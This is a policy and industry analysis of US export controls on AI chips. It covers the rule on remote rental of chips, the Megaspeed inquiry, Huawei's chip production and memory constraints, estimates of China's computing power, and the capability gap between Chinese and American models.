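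The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. This gives American cloud companies an advantage, because a Malaysian competitor in the same city needs a licence to import the same chips. The exemption doesn't cover the control on remote use, so an American operator in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers above the threshold still needs a licence.

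BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, returned to its older lists of countries and added these five. Much of the rest of the world can import advanced chips without a licence, unless another control applies to the buyer or the intended use.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a BIS regulation. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which had disagreed with the Treasury over how hard to press China. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement and was due to meet Xi Jinping that week. Case-by-case licences give an American president something to offer in such talks, as the H20 chip did in 2025.

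### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out Nvidia chips, and US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it also diverted some to China. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and took its present name in 2023. Bloomberg calculated that its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between then and November 2025 (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia.

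American officials noticed that these imports did not match the capacity of the data centres that Megaspeed had disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. The mismatch could mean that chips had gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in undisclosed data centres. An unlicensed shipment to China would have been a crime, while renting the same chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia was largely permitted. After an investigation, the New York Times alleged in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

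Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and had hired an American law firm to inventory its chips and review its compliance. In 2025 Nvidia rejected the claim that Megaspeed had ties to China. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have since disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list that June, four months before the newspaper's investigation appeared.

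On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a lower standard than proof of involvement. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day his country's own investigation would continue.

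The listing came about two years after the inquiry began, a delay that a lack of staff only partly explains. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had favoured listing Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the administration had also held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

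### Whether the rule can be enforced

The rule depends on sellers and data centres knowing who their customers are. BIS requires them to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in China or the other embargoed countries. Such a check may reveal little about a company like Megaspeed, whose registered parent is Swiftdata, a Singapore company with a Singaporean as its only director. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address, it found an interior design firm. A lender or a large customer may also have considerable influence over a data centre without owning any of it.

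BIS can't see from outside what a chip is being used for, either. It has to rely on the operator's records to tell whether Chinese customers are using 700 chips or 7,000, and whether they are using them to recommend products or to train a model. Operators have some reason to keep honest records, because an operator that breaks the rule could lose access to future Nvidia chips. This threat is stronger for a company that plans to keep expanding than for one that already has all the chips it needs, since those chips will keep working.

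The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

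Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. But it opposes compulsory controls inside its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking features in the H20 chip, but Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Compulsory checks could give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic chips.

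Location checks would help against smuggling, because they could expose a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China. They would do nothing about renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. The concern with renting is who the customer is and what they use the chip for.

Companies may also challenge the rule in court or in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have a good argument that they broke no law, so BIS will probably find it easier to stop future rentals than to punish past ones.

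BIS needs the host countries' help with much of this, because their police and company registries can reach places that its own officers can't. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Singapore was reviewing the rule in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Its government has cooperated over Megaspeed, but it is easier for a host country to help investigate suspected smuggling than to turn away Chinese customers who pay for its data centres and break none of its laws.

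## Chinese-made chips and how much computing power China gets

Chinese companies also make their own AI chips, and Huawei makes the most. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Each Ascend chip is much slower than Nvidia's, so together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Much of the difference is due to US export controls, mainly those on chipmaking machines and the memory used in AI chips rather than those on finished chips.

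### Designing and printing the chip

Design is the strongest part of China's AI chip industry. Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies all design AI chips. Getting those chips made is harder. TSMC is not allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei, so Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

The factory prints the circuits by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the factory etches the pattern into the surface, and the process repeats for each layer. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC has older machines that use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It prints finer lines with them by printing a single layer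 in several passes, which takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error.

SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) repeated an earlier forecast that mainland China's manufacturing processes would lag "for a relatively long time".

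The controls on chipmaking machines have gaps. They are stricter for factories that make advanced chips than for those that make older kinds, which works only if the two are separate in practice. The research firm SemiAnalysis described two SMIC factories joined by a bridge, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them.

### How many chips work

Some of the chips on every wafer have defects. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die:

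Share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

SMIC's real figures aren't public. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect rate gives these results for larger dies.

| Die | Area, mm² | Share that work |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | about 400 | 35% |
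| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% |

Manufacturers can salvage some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, so the real losses may be smaller. But the table shows why Huawei shrank the dies when it moved from the 910C, its best chip of 2025, to the 950. On these assumptions, a wafer of the smaller dies yields about twice as much working silicon, though each chip contains less of it. By Huawei's own figures, the 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the newer 950DT about 490 trillion. The 950 partly makes up for this with native support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C lacks.

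Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because SMIC didn't have to make them all. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. So a good part of what looks like Chinese output in 2025 was made by Taiwanese and South Korean companies and reached Huawei through intermediaries or from stockpiles.

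### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and connects to it through thousands of tiny wires. It sets how fast the chip can read a model's weights. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States placed export controls on it in December 2024.

Chinese firms expected this and bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei's output for 2026 therefore depends on what memory it can get for each chip model. The last column of the table below converts Epoch AI's unit estimates into H100 equivalents, counting each 950 as about half an H100 and each 910C as a little under 0.8.

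| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Korean, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year thus depends on foreign memory that the company can't easily replace. Only 14% comes from chips with Chinese HBM.

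The 950PR lets Huawei make AI chips despite the shortage of HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but in a photograph that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the kind used in phones and laptops. It delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 on the 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts and for recommendation systems, which depend less on memory speed, and keeps its scarce HBM for chips used to generate answers and train models.

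Memory should hold Huawei back less as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. The computing power Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM would therefore still be about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, which would cost more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11%.

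### Packaging

Packaging puts the processor dies and the memory together on one base, usually another piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Since SMIC can't print much denser circuits, most of Huawei's planned improvement up to 2028 has to come from fitting more or larger dies into each package. This is a reasonable bet, because Chinese firms have assembled chips for foreign companies for decades and American controls don't restrict many of the necessary tools. But one bad connection can ruin an expensive package full of good dies.

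Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking two layers of SMIC's circuits can nearly double the number of transistors per square millimetre without better lithography. Huawei started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, in 2026, but its first folded AI chip isn't due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

### The Atlas 950 and Nvidia's racks

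Huawei is strongest at the last step, joining chips into one system. The table compares Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's B300, one of the two chips that make up most of Nvidia's 2026 output. The 950DT figures are those Huawei lists for the chip inside its Atlas 950 system.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed, quadrillion operations per second | 1.8 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
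| Link to other chips, terabytes per second each way | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| Chips in one fast network | up to 1,024 | 72 |
| Price (Epoch AI's assumption) | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The B300 is 7.6 times as fast at arithmetic but only twice as fast at reading memory. The two chips may offer about the same value for money to a customer who mainly generates text for a few users at a time, but Nvidia's chip is much better value for training. Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, reads memory at 22 terabytes per second and widens both gaps.

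Huawei compensates for weak chips by using more of them. A full Atlas 950 of 1,024 chips does about 1.9 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s, and its chips together read memory about seven times as fast. This design suits mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's, which activate only a few of their parts at a time. When such a model is spread over hundreds of chips, each chip holds only a small part of it and the messages between chips are short, so each chip's weakness matters less.

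The drawbacks of Huawei's system are its power use, size and complexity. Each cabinet of 64 chips draws about 100 kilowatts, so the 16 compute cabinets need about 1.6 megawatts. An Nvidia rack draws well under 200 kilowatts, so Huawei's system uses more than eight times the power for less than twice the arithmetic. Older Ascend chips in a working data centre are also inefficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI's data centres had about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent at the end of 2025. Energy is only a few per cent of the cost of developing a model, so a developer can accept this inefficiency if the grid can supply the power.

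Size also makes communication between chips harder. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them do so at once. Huawei managed this with 384 chips in its previous system, but not with the 8,192 that Xu announced for the Atlas 950 in 2025. Those chips are connected in groups of 64, which combine into groups of 1,024 and then into the full 8,192, and data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that can get congested. Engineers have to arrange each program so that the heaviest traffic stays between nearby chips, using Huawei software that is much less mature than Nvidia's.

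The system on Huawei's product page is also smaller than the one Xu announced. It has at most 1,024 chips, each with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144. Huawei may still deliver the full version. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers had more than 1,000 of Huawei's older 384-chip systems by September 2026.

Xu said that the 8,192-chip version would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's coming Rubin system. It would also have 56.8 times as many processors, if the two dies in each Rubin chip are counted separately. By Huawei's numbers, one Rubin chip has the computing power of about 17 Ascends. Peddie compares floor space in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*. Huawei needs 160 cabinets for 16 quintillion 4-bit operations per second, while Nvidia gets 18 quintillion from five.

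### Beijing's stance and Nvidia's halt

Beijing has resisted imports of Nvidia chips that Washington allows, even though domestic chips are scarce. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) described H200 shipments as stuck in regulatory limbo while Beijing pushed companies towards domestic hardware. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

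There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials told buyers, but Beijing evidently did not block every purchase. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At about $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, with more than a third of the computing power of Huawei's average quarterly output. Beijing may have been rationing imports so that developers got some of the chips they needed and Huawei kept most of its orders, but no official has described such a policy.

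On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement between the two governments. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. US licensing policy had not changed.

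US politics is a likely reason Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and the company's business with China was under heavy scrutiny. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The same day, Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls and national security.

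Huang returned within days, but Nvidia kept tightening its restrictions. ChinaTechNews' *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, where Chinese companies rent many of their chips. How long that halt will last is also unknown.

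### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Huang's argument that a ban gives Huawei a protected market has some support. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia when they had the choice. In 2024 they legally received about a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910Bs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened. Even customers who would rather buy Nvidia can help Huawei by giving it feedback. Xu said that after DeepSeek released its model, customers brought Huawei many complaints and suggestions about Ascend, and Huawei responded by promising to publish most of its chip software.

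The reply is that Beijing wanted independence in chips long before the export controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and King's College London points out that its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls. The Institute for Progress adds that Beijing can create demand for domestic chips whenever it likes by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure, and that Huawei can't meet existing demand.

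The dates show that the Chinese government would have funded a chip industry even without export controls, but not that Alibaba or ByteDance would have bought its products, so Huang has a point about customers. Limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while limits on chipmaking machines and memory restrict how many it can supply. In 2026 the supply limits matter more, so extra orders mostly raise Huawei's revenue and make customers wait longer.

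That could change as the revenue pays for new factories. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic case, where Chinese memory production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Adding up the routes

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's computing power by route, counting chips through roughly the end of 2025. The right-hand column below gives rough additions for 2026, based on Nvidia's reported sales and Epoch AI's estimates. All figures are H100 equivalents.

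| Route | Held at end of 2025 | 90% range | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | at least 80,000 |
| Ascend 910C, many with dies from TSMC | 499,000 | see next row | 340,000 |
| Other Chinese-designed chips | 405,000 | 560,000–1.1 million with the 910C | 540,000 (Huawei only) |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 480,000 at the 2025 pace |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | unknown |
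| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | about 1.4 million, plus any growth in renting |

The figures for legal imports are the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. The smuggling figures are much less certain. Epoch AI's estimate through 2025 is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 2026 smuggling figure repeats Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and could be too high now that prosecutors have broken up several large networks.

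Renting is the largest route and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that it would add 56% to the computing power that China owns. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) suggests that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60%. Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, because most of the data moves between chips in the same building, and how far away the engineers are hardly matters. ChinaTalk is more pessimistic because of the delay in sending data to distant chips.

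A second ChinaTalk analyst checked the total by estimating how much computing power China's models would need for training and users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the Chinese government's figure for June 2025 as 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. This is less than half of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China half a year later. Some of the difference is growth, and the official count may leave out smuggled chips.

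The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The world total was roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the United States had about 14 million, seven times China's share. The ratio falls to about five to one if China's total includes the chips that Chinese companies rent, although some of those chips are in American data centres and so are counted for both countries.

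The gap probably grew in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100 equivalents during the year, more than existed worldwide at the start of it. If 72% of those go to the United States, the country will add about 17 million, or 12 times what China gains from imports, Huawei and smuggling together. Many companies also have to share China's supply. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, almost as many as there were in all of China.

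## What the chip shortage has done to Chinese models

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months. Chinese developers say they need more chips, and in 2026 at least one publicly ran short of capacity. Some analysts still conclude from the small gap that the export controls failed, or even helped China by forcing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

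### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The gap is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. American models have led the index continuously since 2023. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

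CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American models that were only two months old. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI included two non-public tests, which developers are less likely to have trained on, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both.

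CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so CAISI may have an interest in finding that the controls work. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to make sure it was running the model properly.

Two newer Chinese models came closer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. *Kimi K3*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, Interconnects, estimated that the model had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it at least four months behind, and more likely six.

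The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar range for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so comparing open models with closed ones is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with US ones.

| Source | Period or date | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4–14) |
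| UK institute, in The Decoder | early 2025 | open and closed models | 6–10 |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | by mid-2026 | open and closed models | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | open and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3–5 |
| *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* | 2026 | Kimi K3 | at least 4, probably 6 |

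The gap also depends on the skill being tested. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind the leaders at breaking into computers. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the models had to produce working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

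### Why percentages mislead

Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3%, the lowest on record.

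The size of these differences in test scores depends on how hard the tests are. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 800, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. At that ratio, DeepSeek's model would solve 98.8% of easy tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9% of the time, but only 42% of harder tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time.

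On three sets of competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 96–100% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96–97%. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44%. An average that includes many easy tests will therefore show the models as nearly equal even if they differ widely on the hard ones.

### How the gap has moved

Most estimates for 2026 are below the seven-month average for 2023–2025, so the gap has probably narrowed a little. It changes with each new release rather than narrowing steadily. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's four-month-old o1-mini but below its one-month-old o1.

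The gap widened again in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 in July, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored 145 to the nearest point, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. That rise is larger than the scores' uncertainty of two or three points. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 then closed part of the gap in 2026.

Because models come out months apart, the measured lag between Chinese and American models also depends on how it is counted. A Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous author scaling01 points out that an analyst can count from the American model just above it, count from the one just below it, or compare smooth lines fitted through both countries' results. scaling01 prefers the lines.

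Epoch AI finds that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or eight index points. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. Either the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026 or the two methods measure the lag differently. A change from seven months to four is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up.

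### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed half of this gap to less efficient models and training, and half to less efficient use of data.

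In their December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less computation, and that they planned to fix this by using more. The explanation is plausible because a model learns facts mainly during the first and largest stage of training, and later engineering adds few.

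Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could put a huge amount of computing power into research on its next models, while Alibaba needed most of its own to serve customers. Lin gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang argued that American companies have strong unreleased models, while Chinese developers publish most of their best. If Tang is right, the measurements above understate the gap, because they mostly cover models on public sale.

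Chinese developers have a motive to blame chips, because it excuses weak results and may win them state support. But they also have reasons to keep quiet. Z.ai, for example, had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and investors don't like to hear that a company is falling behind. Executives at rival companies also gave similar accounts over a year and a half, which makes it less likely that they were just making excuses.

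### The delays of November 2026

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people who spoke to Reuters anonymously and reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next main model. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one behind Z.ai's current products. Z.ai then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but one source said the new American rule on rented chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

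Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German summary of the reporting. The summary also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

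A longer interval between releases increases a developer's lag even if each new model is no further behind at launch than the last. Suppose a Moonshot model is five months behind when it comes out. By the time a successor replaces it, it will be 11 months behind if releases are six months apart, and 17 months behind if they are 12 months apart.

The reports support a weaker conclusion than the headlines, because Z.ai's delay so far is not mainly due to chips. The source blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The rental rule had been in force for only a week, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to get a licence, so its effect on both developers is still a forecast. The forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS has promised to consider licences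 case by case.

In the same week, Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. People who argue that a shortage makes Chinese engineers inventive have this kind of improvement in mind.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

The most famous example is DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek published unusually full figures for it. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule for training compute gives:

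6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of that, and two years after GPT-4's release, an updated version of DeepSeek-V3 scored about ten points higher than GPT-4 on the index.

DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives about 327 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989.5 trillion, which is the same as the H100's. The real share is slightly higher, because the chip-hours include some for later stages of training and the rule leaves out part of the arithmetic.

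That share of the chip's peak is ordinary. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model, which it trained on unrestricted H100s in 2024. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and it achieved only about 17% of that higher peak. So DeepSeek saved computing power mainly with a design that needs few operations per token, not by running its chips unusually hard. If the model had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many FLOP.

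DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow link to other chips. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores for moving data and scheduled the calculations to overlap with most of the communication. An H100 would have needed less of this, so the export controls took up some of DeepSeek's engineering time and slowed each chip somewhat.

DeepSeek priced the chip-hours at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. In January 2025 this figure helped push Nvidia's share price down 17% in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many expensive chips. But according to DeepSeek's report, the sum covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data.

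Denain and Wu found that final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of research compute spending at three other companies. If DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run was a similar share, its research compute cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. Buying the 2,048 chips at about $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek-V3 was still cheap by American standards, but a company with only $5.6 million could not have developed it.

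### Did the controls backfire?

In written testimony to a congressional committee, the China analyst Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as resorting to algorithms and engineering to make up for scarce computing power. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs like DeepSeek-V3's. Some argue that the shortage taught these developers to build good models cheaply, and customers worldwide now use those models. If the United States had sold them all the chips they wanted, the argument goes, they might have copied the expensive American approach.

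Some Chinese models' results look impressive relative to the compute used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3, nearly 90 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, so other American models would make a fairer comparison. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much training compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher, an improvement that American developers make in about four months.

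Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group takes the argument furthest. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reports Triolo's view that the American strategy has failed at many levels and greatly damaged American companies' research budgets and supply chains. In the same article, Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research thinks that the controls have hurt China's ability to make chips cheaply and in quantity, but that Chinese firms still get foreign chips through smuggling and overseas cloud services.

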